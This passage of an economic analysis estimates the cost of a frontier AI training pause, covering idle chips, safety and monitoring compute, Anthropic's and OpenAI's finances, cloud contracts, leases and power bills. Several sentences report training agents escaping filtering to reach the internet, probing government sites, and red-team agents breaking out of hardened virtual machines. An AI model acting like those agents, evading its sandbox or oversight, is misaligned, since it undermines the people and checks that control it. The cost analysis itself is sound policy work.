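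The recovery rate therefore depends on how a pause is enforced. If regulators prohibited training above a certain model size, a lab could respond as OpenAI did in August. If they ordered labs to disconnect the shared systems that training clusters use, the result would be closer to what happened in July, at least until engineers had built replacements for those systems. At the reference campus, each week without replacement work costs about $150 million.

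### The wider pause in September

OpenAI paused again in September, this time more broadly. On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

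OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The broader pause probably began a few days after the first run stopped. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after disclosing other incidents on September 25. The full pause may therefore have lasted only about six days. OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

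The September pause is less useful as evidence about cost because OpenAI's account of it has been qualitative. *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's November 30 post proposing shared safety standards, describes the decision to pause as carrying a competitive cost. A news summary of the post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), gives no dollar amount and does not mention how the freed chips were used during the pause.

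The reference campus has fixed costs of about $22 million a day. At that rate, each gigawatt of computing that stood completely idle would have cost roughly between $130 million over six days and $240 million over eleven. If other work had filled 85% of the capacity and been worth the full cost of the capacity it used, the loss would have been roughly $20 million to $36 million per gigawatt. These estimates exclude the cost of engineering work and any advantage lost to competitors.

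The true figure depends on how much work the September rules still allowed. They applied only to OpenAI's most capable models, so researchers could again use chips for smaller ones. But the rules also covered evaluation and tool use, which the company had used in the summer to test its safeguards.

### Safety work as a use for freed chips

Advocates of a pause often want labs to spend the time on safety research, which also needs computing. OpenAI did some of this during its summer restrictions. It says most of the GPUs in Astra-class RL experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. When the company later moved jobs into more secure environments, it prioritized work on safety and on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended.

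OpenAI also used its strongest models for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes high-compute runs in which agents tested the barriers around OpenAI's training systems. The agents found escapes from hardened virtual machines (software-simulated computers with extra protection), new routes to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate with each other.

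Safety work of this kind often requires the activity a pause is meant to stop. The July tests were RL experiments on Astra-class models, so a strict ban on training those models would have prohibited the tests. In September, OpenAI suspended evaluation and tool use for its best models but made further red-teaming a condition of restarting, so at least some of that testing must have been exempt or have used less capable models. A government order would need explicit exemptions for such work, and inspectors would need a way to tell a safety experiment from ordinary training.

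Safety work could also become a larger and more regular part of a lab's computing. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. Some of the evidence for this documentation would come from running tests on the models, which uses chips.

### How much computing monitoring could use

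Monitoring is the only kind of safety work for which OpenAI has published a figure for how much computing it uses. Small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more computing to review what the model did. In August, OpenAI estimated that the whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, with large differences between workloads.

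This is less than the fifth of a data center described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. For every 100 GPUs running a monitored model, the monitoring takes about 20 more, which is a sixth of the combined 120. The share is smaller at a site that also does unmonitored work.

Suppose a pause frees a third of the reference campus, and the other two thirds run only previously unmonitored inference. Monitoring all of it would take 13% of the campus, or 40% of the freed capacity. The chips used for monitoring would account for $88 million of the freed third's $220 million monthly fixed cost.

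In practice, a pause would create much less new demand than this. By November, OpenAI was already monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Monitoring that already runs on other chips isn't a new use for idle ones. A pause in frontier RL would even free some monitoring capacity, because a model's attempts at RL tasks are themselves inference and would no longer need to be monitored.

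Monitoring also brings in no direct revenue. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not directly pass the cost on to customers, eWeek reported. Using freed chips for monitoring recovers part of the fixed bill only if the lab would otherwise have rented more chips for the job. A lab that could cancel plans to rent $88 million a month of extra capacity for monitoring would recover 40% of the freed third's fixed bill. A lab that started monitoring only because it had spare chips would recover nothing, though the public might still benefit from safer models.

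The same is true of other safety research. Its benefits may be much larger than the rent on the chips, but most go to people who don't pay the lab's bills. A lab could therefore put all its freed machines to good use during a long pause and still have trouble paying for them. This matters little in a pause of a week or two. OpenAI said in September that it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to Condon. A lab that expects more pauses could keep safety experiments ready to run, so that fewer chips sit idle in the first days of the next one.

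## The view that a pause would ease the labs' finances

Some people argue that AI labs would be financially better off if they all stopped frontier training for a while, because each could support itself on sales of its current models. Labs pay for research long before it earns anything, while their finished models already bring in money.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported the premise, though neither was arguing for a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that the company made a profit on inference and would be very profitable if it didn't pay for training. In an interview the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a hypothetical company that spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on a better model, which earns $2 billion in 2025,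 and in 2025 it spends $10 billion on the next one. Each of the first two models earns twice its training cost, yet the company loses $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025. If it had trained nothing in 2025, it would have made $2 billion that year.

### Why labs might gain by stopping together

If training costs so much, a lab could in principle stop on its own. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, attribute the labs' failure to do so to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

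Suppose two labs each earn $10 million a month from customers and spend $4 million a month on training. If both train, each keeps $6 million, and if both stop, each keeps $10 million. If only one stops and $7 million of its monthly income moves to its rival, it keeps $3 million while the rival keeps $13 million. Each lab does better by training, whatever the other does, so both train and each keeps $6 million instead of $10 million.

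This example assumes that training only moves customers from one lab to another. If new models also attracted new customers and raised each lab's income to $15 million a month, each lab would keep $11 million after paying for training, and a joint pause would cost each $1 million a month. The disagreement is largely about which case is closer to the truth.

MacCarthy and Klaus argue that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. They note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. They also expect local opposition to slow the construction of data centers, which would make training more expensive and make it harder for either lab to pull ahead. Both could then spend less on training and use more of their computing for inference.

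MacCarthy and Klaus's argument is about slower construction, which, unlike a training pause, doesn't leave a lab paying for capacity it can't use as planned. They also warn that a business built on inference might not work, because companies are trying to control their AI bills and are moving some tasks to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

In *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, an article for the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, Hsiao (2026) writes that a coordinated slowdown could relieve financial pressure on labs. Hsiao cautions, however, that public evidence does not establish that cost pressure motivated recent calls to slow down.

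Financial distress is an unlikely motive for Anthropic to want a pause. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, after paying for all its research (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra. Anthropic could still gain from a pause, but it doesn't need one to survive.

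### How much goes to research and how much to customers

Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus provides the best recent figures. In the first half of the year, the company had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Its cost of revenue, the expense of serving customers, was $2.4 billion (Kahn, *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

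If the cost of revenue was almost all computing, customers accounted for about 27% of the computing bill. The other $6.5 billion went mostly to research and training. That amount is estimated by subtraction and may include other uses, such as serving Claude's free users.

Kahn gives a higher figure of $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. This cannot be right, because it exceeds Anthropic's entire computing expense. The figure is probably the company's whole research budget, including salaries.

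On these numbers, serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which matches the 85% gross margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. So the claim that inference is profitable apart from training easily holds for Anthropic. But the 85% leaves out the cost of developing the models. A lab normally has to keep paying that cost because its models lose customers as rivals release better ones. A coordinated pause would slow that loss and let each lab sell its current models for longer.

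OpenAI's finances are much less clear. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, expects the company to go public only in 2027, so it has not had to publish a prospectus like Anthropic's. The best figures are for 2025, when it had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. These figures come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified.

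OpenAI would probably have lost money in 2025 even without training. Epoch AI attributes half of the company's computing costs to research. If all $34 billion of OpenAI's costs had been computing, removing that half would have saved $17 billion and left a loss of about $4 billion. The real saving would have been smaller because computing was only part of the total. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest computing supplier. If that was roughly the whole computing bill, research accounted for about $8 billion, and the loss without it would have been around $13 billion.

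This does not necessarily contradict Altman, who may have been leaving out salaries, sales and other costs that a pause wouldn't remove. The 2025 figures may also be a poor guide to late 2026, because OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling each year, according to You.

### Anthropic's results without the research bill

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. If its $6.5 billion of research computing had cost nothing and sales had stayed the same, it would have made an operating profit of about $5.9 billion, or 36% of revenue. It would have broken even by saving 11% of the research computing bill.

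A pause would not save the whole $6.5 billion, because smaller experiments would continue. If half of research computing had stopped and Anthropic had been able to stop paying for it, its profit would have been about $2.6 billion.

If Anthropic had still had to pay for all of that capacity but could have used it to serve customers, its loss without new customers would have been the same $693 million. Any new sales would have been nearly all profit, since Anthropic would have been paying for the machines anyway. In the first half, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in $6.80 of revenue. At that rate, selling a tenth of the research capacity would have added $4.4 billion in revenue.

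| Anthropic, first half of 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 16.3 | 17.0 | −0.7 |
| Research computing removed | 16.3 | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Research computing paid for, a tenth of it sold at current prices | 20.7 | 17.0 | 3.7 |
| Research computing paid for, all of it sold after a 60% price cut | 24.3 | 17.0 | 7.3 |

The last row assumes that Anthropic would have to cut prices for everyone to sell all its capacity. It would then handle about 3.7 times as much customer work, so it could charge 38% of its current prices and still do as well financially as if it had stopped paying for research computing. At 27% of current prices, it would be back to its reported loss.

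These calculations assume that research machines can serve customers as efficiently as existing inference machines, and they leave out extra sales and support costs. They also assume enough unmet demand for customers to buy nearly four times as much work, which is a demanding assumption. But inference is so profitable that Anthropic could cover the cost of all its research capacity by selling only 15% of it at current prices.

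In a pause, Anthropic could also save money by moving customers onto long-term capacity that training had been using and letting its short-term computing contracts expire. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, about half of its computing bill. Rijo reports that this capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under the company's multi-year deals. Without any of that spending, Anthropic's $567 million operating loss for the quarter would have been a profit of about $4.4 billion. The actual saving would be lower because permitted experiments would still need some machines.

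### Would revenue hold up?

All of these results take revenue as given, although Anthropic has planned its spending around rapid growth. By early November it had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Parekh puts its five-year leases for Google's TPU chips at about $161 billion. That averages $2.7 billion a month, compared with $3.3 billion a month for all its computing in the third quarter.

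Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales in June. That is roughly $1 for every $80 of its own commitments. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet them. A pause that held sales at their current level could therefore improve its accounts for a few quarters, then leave it with bills it had expected to pay from higher revenue.

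It is uncertain how much of the growth comes from new models. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Some were presumably still finding uses for AI that older models could have handled, and that kind of growth could continue during a pause. But Anthropic also released several new models in the same period, and the retention figure doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

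Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about $4.6 billion after the cost of serving the extra usage. Research computing had cost about $3.3 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. By a rough calculation, skipping that research would have cost Anthropic more in the third quarter alone than it saved in one quarter if more than about 70% of the growth came from models the research produced. The savings would end with the pause, but Anthropic would keep losing sales until it caught up.

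The effect on revenue would be delayed, because labs could still sell models they had finished before the pause. A pause of a month or two might barely affect revenue at first, but a year-long pause would give customers time to notice that no better models had come out.

Prices could also fall in a coordinated pause. Labs that could no longer compete by releasing better models might compete harder on price, and they would have a lot of spare capacity to sell. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions on new model versions and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The prisoner's dilemma example leaves out this possible loss because it assumes that both labs keep their full $10 million when they stop.

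### What a lab could lose by pausing alone

A lab that pauses alone faces all these problems while its rivals keep improving their models. Anthropic's third quarter is a mild example of what can happen to a lab that falls behind. Its quarterly revenue growth dropped from about 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, but also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Revenue still grew, so the quarter suggests that having weaker models than rivals might slow a lab's growth, but it doesn't show customers leaving in large numbers.

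A lab could lose more customers without hurting its finances if it could stop paying for research computing. On the first-half figures, Anthropic could have lost 47% of its revenue and still matched its reported result if it had paid none of the $6.5 billion for research computing. If it had to keep paying for all its machines and found no other use for them, each 10% of revenue lost would have cost it about $270 million a month.

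Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI. A lab with that strategy would expect a pause to slow its later progress as well as lose it current customers, because each improvement would also have helped it make the next one. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to test this, since its existing models remained competitive throughout.

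### The value of better models that arrive later

Customers and the wider economy also lose out when better models arrive late. In a short forum post from September 1, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asks how much benefit the world would lose per unit of time if labs stopped or heavily slowed frontier training.

The post suggests measuring the cost of a pause by comparing two scenarios. In the first, frontier training is paused, but everyone can download models as good as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra, and teams can adjust them each year with, say, a hundredth of the computing used to train them. People can still improve the software around the models, reorganize their companies to make better use of them, and run data centers more efficiently. In the second, frontier training continues. The cost of the pause is the difference in economic growth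 and AI capabilities between the two, measured over one year, five years or longer. This comparison avoids crediting new models with gains that people could have gotten from existing ones.

Charlie_Guthmann had not seen a good analysis of the question, but one estimate gives a sense of scale. MacCarthy and Klaus cite a November 2026 Bank of England report that found AI had added about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. In a $30 trillion economy, losing one year of that contribution would leave output $30 billion to $60 billion a year lower until the economy caught up. By comparison, the reference campus has fixed costs of about $8 billion a year.

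The true loss could be much smaller or much larger. Companies are still learning to use existing models, so part of AI's contribution would continue during a pause. But later models might add far more than earlier ones have, especially if they speed up scientific research.

This loss is different from the unrecovered cost of the machines, and adding the two in full would double-count part of it. Suppose a month of training would use chips with a fixed bill of $100 million and produce a better model worth $300 million to the lab and everyone else. If a pause prevents the training and the chips sit idle, society loses $300 million in total, because the $100 million is owed with or without the pause. If the chips do other work worth $60 million, the loss falls to $240 million. The unrecovered cost is then only $40 million, so a lab could recover most of its fixed bill while the public still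 lost much from the delay.

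## Which bills can be stopped: cloud contracts, leases, electricity and staff

A lab that pauses training can limit its losses by using its machines for other work or by no longer paying for them. How far it can cut those payments depends on its contracts. It can end some with three months' notice, while others run for up to ten years and require payment even if the machines are idle.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

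Anthropic's share prospectus is the most detailed public account of a lab's computing contracts. The November 10 version lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. That averages $5.9 billion a month, almost twice the $3.3 billion a month Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter, because suppliers are still delivering much of the capacity. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, or about $8.9 billion a month.

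A training pause would waste far less than the $5.9 billion, because that sum covers inference as well as research. About $1.5 billion a month could be wasted if a pause freed a quarter of Anthropic's capacity, or about $2.9 billion if it freed half.

Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud companies are among the hardest to escape. It has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion, according to the November 2 version of its prospectus (reported in Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic owes these minimums "regardless of actual usage", according to the original filing (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). It can end the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. It can also drop any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

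| Supplier | Commitment | Average, $ billion a month | How Anthropic can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | 1.4 | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | 0.9 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to mid-2033 | 0.6 | Serious breach, or capacity not delivered |
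| Broadcom-related chip leases | About $161 billion over five years | 2.7 | Default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 3.1 at full delivery | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The monthly averages add up to more than $5.9 billion because some of the capacity hasn't arrived and the SpaceX contracts may end early.

The minimums have been rising. An earlier confidential draft of the prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, put them at $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*. By November their total had grown by $23.7 billion. Each increase gives Anthropic more capacity but makes its bills harder to cut in a pause.

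Anthropic could still save some money despite a minimum, because it pays Google or Amazon the difference only if its spending falls below the agreed amount. Suppose it would normally spend $2.0 billion a month with Google, and a pause cuts its needs to $1.5 billion. That is still above the average minimum of $1.4 billion, so it could save the whole $0.5 billion, provided it hadn't separately reserved the machines it no longer needed. If its needs fell to $1.0 billion, it would owe Google $0.4 billion a month for computing it didn't need.

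The effect of a short pause also depends on how often the supplier compares spending with the minimum. If Google checked only the total in 2033, Anthropic could make up a three-month shortfall by using more capacity later, but with quarterly checks it would lose that money.

### Chip leases that Anthropic can pay in notes

Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, are also nearly impossible to cancel, because neither side can end them except after a default, according to KSL's report. But Anthropic can postpone much of the rent by paying up to $42 billion of it in notes, which are promises to pay later, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic can use the notes only to pay quarterly fees under the chip lease and can't draw them as cash.

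The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with notes, it would owe $1.09 billion after a year and $1.31 billion after three. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period" under the agreement. The notes could help Anthropic conserve cash during a pause, but they would increase the total cost of the idle chips.

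Anthropic may not need that help soon. By Sean's account, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover its commitments of $5.9 billion a month for 22 months without revenue. This estimate excludes salaries and other expenses, but also the proceeds of the November share offering. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei has said Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. A training pause might produce such a scenario, although Amodei was talking about weak demand, not a ban on training.

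### The SpaceX capacity and its 90-day notice

The SpaceX contracts are the main exception to these rigid terms, because either company can cancel on 90 days' written notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027. Zinner reports that the contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The arrangement began smaller, at $1.25 billion a month according to SpaceX's May share prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes.

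Cancelling a cloud contract saves nothing if the pause ends before the notice period does. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Anthropic could leave one contract by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May, so it would save nothing in a pause from January 1 to March 31. If all the labs paused until June 30 instead, and the two contracts were equal in size, Anthropic would save three months of payments on the first and one month on the second. That is about $6.2 billion of the $18.6 billion that the capacity would cost over the half year.

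Cancelling can also raise a lab's costs when training resumes. SpaceX could have rented the machines to another customer by then, and Anthropic would have to find replacements, perhaps at a higher price. A lab that expects a six-month pause might keep paying rent for a few idle months to keep its machines. The restart cost in the formula for unrecovered cost should include any extra rent a lab pays to get capacity back.

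In a longer pause, the right to cancel could protect Anthropic from most of the waste. SpaceX's capacity is probably part of the costly short-term computing that Anthropic could replace with long-term machines freed from training. Forlini reports that Anthropic already has software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies. This should make the switch easier. If SpaceX's capacity costs 50% more for the same work, $2.1 billion a month of freed long-term capacity could replace all $3.1 billion a month of SpaceX's.

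Anthropic intends to make this switch anyway as its own long-term capacity arrives, so a pause would mostly bring the savings forward. SpaceX would lose the revenue that Anthropic saved. An unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5.0 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. If SpaceX couldn't find a new tenant, it would bear the cost of the idle machines instead of Anthropic.

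When the headline total for the 12 months after September was $69.8 billion, Cape Fear Advisors classed $45.8 billion of it as longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion as conditional or terminable arrangements. The remaining $19.7 billion is about what SpaceX's capacity would cost up to the earliest dates on which Anthropic could leave. Without that $19.7 billion, the average monthly payment would be about $4.2 billion. If Anthropic keeps the capacity all year, as it probably will without a pause, it will pay more than the published total.

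### Commitments that might never take effect

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments were conditional or could be terminated in early November, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Some depend on whether the supplier can get financing, buildings or permits. For example, a $34.9 billion commitment to Lambda, which rents out GPUs, lapses if Lambda doesn't get a lease on its facility.

A pause could prevent some of these conditions from being met. If lenders became less willing to finance new data centers, suppliers might not be able to build them, and Anthropic would not have to pay for them. This would barely reduce its bills in the first year, since 98% of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027. A pause of several years could reduce them much more.

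Far less is public about OpenAI's contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of contracts signed by OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Public documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of these contracts. It can cancel part of the remaining $42.4 billion, which is with CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras. Even generous cancellation terms would probably have helped little during OpenAI's 2026 pauses, because each lasted about two weeks or less.

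### Would a government order excuse payment?

A lab that pauses voluntarily has no obvious excuse for not paying its suppliers. If a government orders the pause, the lab's obligation to pay may depend on whether the order is addressed to the lab or to the company that runs the machines.

Under its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, CoreWeave may suspend service when a court order or a binding demand from a regulator requires it, or because of force majeure (events outside a party's control). OpenAI doesn't owe fees for service it misses during these suspensions, and its payments restart only when the machines are available again.

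Suppose OpenAI rents $100 million of computing a month under this contract. If a government orders CoreWeave to shut the cluster for three months, OpenAI saves $300 million, and CoreWeave loses that income while its own bills continue. If the government instead bans OpenAI from training large models, CoreWeave can still supply working machines, so the suspension clause does not excuse OpenAI from paying the $300 million, although it can use the machines for inference.

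A regulator's demand counts under the clause only if the agency has authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates, so a new agency that supervised only AI developers might not qualify. OpenAI also keeps paying if a legal or regulatory suspension results solely from its own breach of the contract. That exception could matter if a government ordered a shutdown after an incident like the July cyberattack because a lab's agents had broken into another company's systems, though lawyers would first have to settle whether the lab had breached its contract.

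CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta also allows CoreWeave to suspend service under a government order without liability. Unlike the suspension clause in OpenAI's contract, this one doesn't cancel the customer's fees. The Meta agreement also lists "acts of government" among the force majeure events that excuse CoreWeave from supplying the service. That protects a supplier that can't deliver, but it doesn't address the case of a customer that no longer needs what it ordered.

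Anthropic's minimums with Google and Amazon have "adjustments and exceptions", in Zinner's words. These could conceivably cover a government order, but Anthropic can't assume they do. Courts are usually reluctant to release a customer from a contract just because it has become a bad deal. In 2021, for instance, a federal court in New York ruled that the clothing company Gap still owed rent on stores it had closed under pandemic orders. A lab would have an even weaker case if it could still use its machines to serve customers.

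Refusing to pay wouldn't end the obligation either. If CoreWeave terminates the Meta contract because Meta has breached it, Meta owes all the remaining fees, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the reserved capacity to others. A customer with three years left at $100 million a month would owe $3.6 billion before any resale. If CoreWeave resold the capacity for $70 million a month over the whole period, the debt would fall to $1.08 billion. In a coordinated pause, when many labs had spare machines, the resale price might be much lower and the debt higher.

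Both contracts also restrict subletting. OpenAI may use CoreWeave's machines to serve its own customers, but it needs CoreWeave's permission to rent out or resell the capacity. Meta's contract requires written approval. A paused lab could therefore use such machines for its own inference immediately, but it would have to negotiate before renting them to a university or another company. CoreWeave might have little reason to agree if the sublease would compete with its own sales.

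Ordering labs to stop frontier training would probably waste less computing overall than ordering data centers to shut down, because the machines could still do permitted work. But labs might prefer a shutdown order if it let them stop paying their suppliers. A government could avoid this conflict by stating in the order how labs and suppliers should share the cost, or by compensating one of them.

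### Leases on buildings

A data-center lease lasts much longer than the chips inside the building. Large tenants commonly sign for 10 to 15 years, and some for 20, because landlords borrow against the promised rent. Tenants usually can't end the lease early just because they need less space, and they often pay for electricity, taxes and upkeep on top of the rent.

Two data-center leases announced in 2025 each work out to about $155 million a month per gigawatt of computing equipment. In June, the data-center developer Applied Digital announced that CoreWeave would lease 250 megawatts in North Dakota for about 15 years, for a total of roughly $7 billion. In August, the bitcoin miner TeraWulf announced 10-year agreements with Fluidstack, a cloud company, for a little over 200 megawatts and $3.7 billion.

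This is almost the same as the reference campus's own cost for buildings, cooling and power equipment, which is $152 million a month ($14 billion at 13 cents a year per dollar). A tenant pays this cost as rent and an owner bears it as depreciation and the cost of capital, so the bill should include only one of the two. AIStockWire keeps data-center leases separate from its $1.57 trillion of computing contracts for a similar reason, because tenants often resell leased capacity as cloud computing.

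If a tenant can't pay its rent, a guarantor may have to. Google agreed to cover $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations to TeraWulf, so if Fluidstack lost its customers in a pause, Google could have to pay part of the rent. Nvidia agreed to buy any cloud capacity that CoreWeave doesn't sell, under a deal worth $6.3 billion, according to Verdict. These guarantees protect the landlord or cloud company, but they don't reduce the cost of the idle capacity.

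A lease that hasn't begun may be easier to leave. Anthropic's total commitments in November included an estimated $451.2 billion in future payments on leases that hadn't started by the end of September. AIStockWire notes that Anthropic can terminate some of them, while others depend on the landlord getting money or permits. For a building that is already open, the tenant's best option is usually to sublease it. Subtenants could be hard to find during a coordinated pause, though a building with a large power supply might attract some from outside AI.

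### Electricity

The electricity bill falls fastest when machines stop, but the size of the drop depends on how the site buys its power. The reference campus uses about 590,000 megawatt-hours in an average month, which costs $49 million. If staff shut the servers down completely, the site might need 5% of its usual energy for lighting, security and basic cooling, which would cost about $2 million. Servers left on without work use much more. If they and their cooling drew a fifth of the normal power, the monthly bill would be about $10 million.

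Leaving machines idle cuts the electricity bill, but the savings go to whoever pays the power company. A lab that rents machines at an all-inclusive price pays the same whether or not it uses them, so the cloud company keeps the savings. The lab therefore has a reason to run even low-value jobs, and the cloud company has a reason to offer a small discount if the lab agrees to switch the machines off.

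Utilities increasingly require data centers to pay for power lines and substations whether or not they use them. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved such a tariff for AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area. New data centers that need more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less. The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up period, and a customer that leaves early owes an exit fee.

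In Ohio, large customers can buy the electricity itself from a separate supplier, so this minimum mainly affects the cost of delivery. Suppose delivery is 30% of the reference campus's power bill, or about $15 million a month, and the site normally pays for all the capacity it signed up for. With the machines off, it would still owe 85% of the delivery charge, about $12.6 million, plus a small amount for the energy it used.

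The supplier may have its own minimum. Under a take-or-pay contract for 80% of the campus's usual energy, the owner would owe about $28 million a month for the energy alone. It could reduce the loss by selling the unused power back to the market, if the contract and local rules allowed it. These examples show the range:

| How the campus buys power | Still owed with the machines off, $ million a month |
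|---|---|
| Pays only for the energy it uses | 2 |
| Also owes 85% of delivery charges | 14 |
| Also owes 80% of its usual energy | 40 |
| Same, with unused power resold at $40 per megawatt-hour | 22 |

In these examples the campus buys energy at about $58 per megawatt-hour before delivery. If the market price rose above that, the owner would profit from the power it didn't use. For example, during a heat wave in August 2023, Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner in Texas with a long-term power contract, cut its consumption and received $31.7 million in power credits, more than the bitcoin it mined that month was worth. Prices that high rarely last, so an owner couldn't count on them throughout a long pause. A gigawatt campus might also push down the local price by returning so much power at once.

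Some data centers generate their own power, usually with gas turbines. Most of the fuel cost disappears when the servers stop, but the owner has still paid for the turbines. Suppose the reference campus had enough turbines to supply its full 1.14 gigawatts and they cost $2,000 per kilowatt. At 13 cents a year per dollar of purchase price, they would cost $25 million a month whether or not they ran. With fuel at $28 per megawatt-hour, gas would add about $17 million in a normal month. An idle campus would save most of the $17 million. If it had a suitable grid connection, it could instead run the turbines and sell the power.

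Electricity terms can therefore change the owner's loss by tens of millions of dollars a month, but even the worst case in the table is only about 6% of the campus's total monthly bill.

### Site staff and researchers

A data center's staff are a small expense compared with its equipment. If the reference campus employed 500 technicians, engineers and guards at a full cost of $150,000 a year each, it would spend about $6 million a month on them. The owner would need to keep most of them during a pause, because idle equipment still needs security, cooling and repairs, and trained operators would be hard to replace quickly.

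Researchers cost far more. Kahn puts Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.7 billion, which probably covers the whole research budget. Subtracting the roughly $6.5 billion spent on research computing leaves about $3.2 billion, or $530 million a month. Most of this is probably pay, but it may also include purchased data and outside contractors.

Much of that pay is in shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. At that rate, 1,000 employees would receive $125 million of stock a month. This shrinks existing shareholders' stakes but doesn't use up cash that a paused lab needs for its computing bills.

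A lab could stop paying some of its staff fairly quickly, since US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. But a lab that expected to resume training would be reluctant to dismiss the people who know how to do it. If only one lab paused, rivals would hire them within weeks. OpenAI moved people to security and safety work during its pauses, and a lab that does this loses only the difference in value between their old work and their new work.

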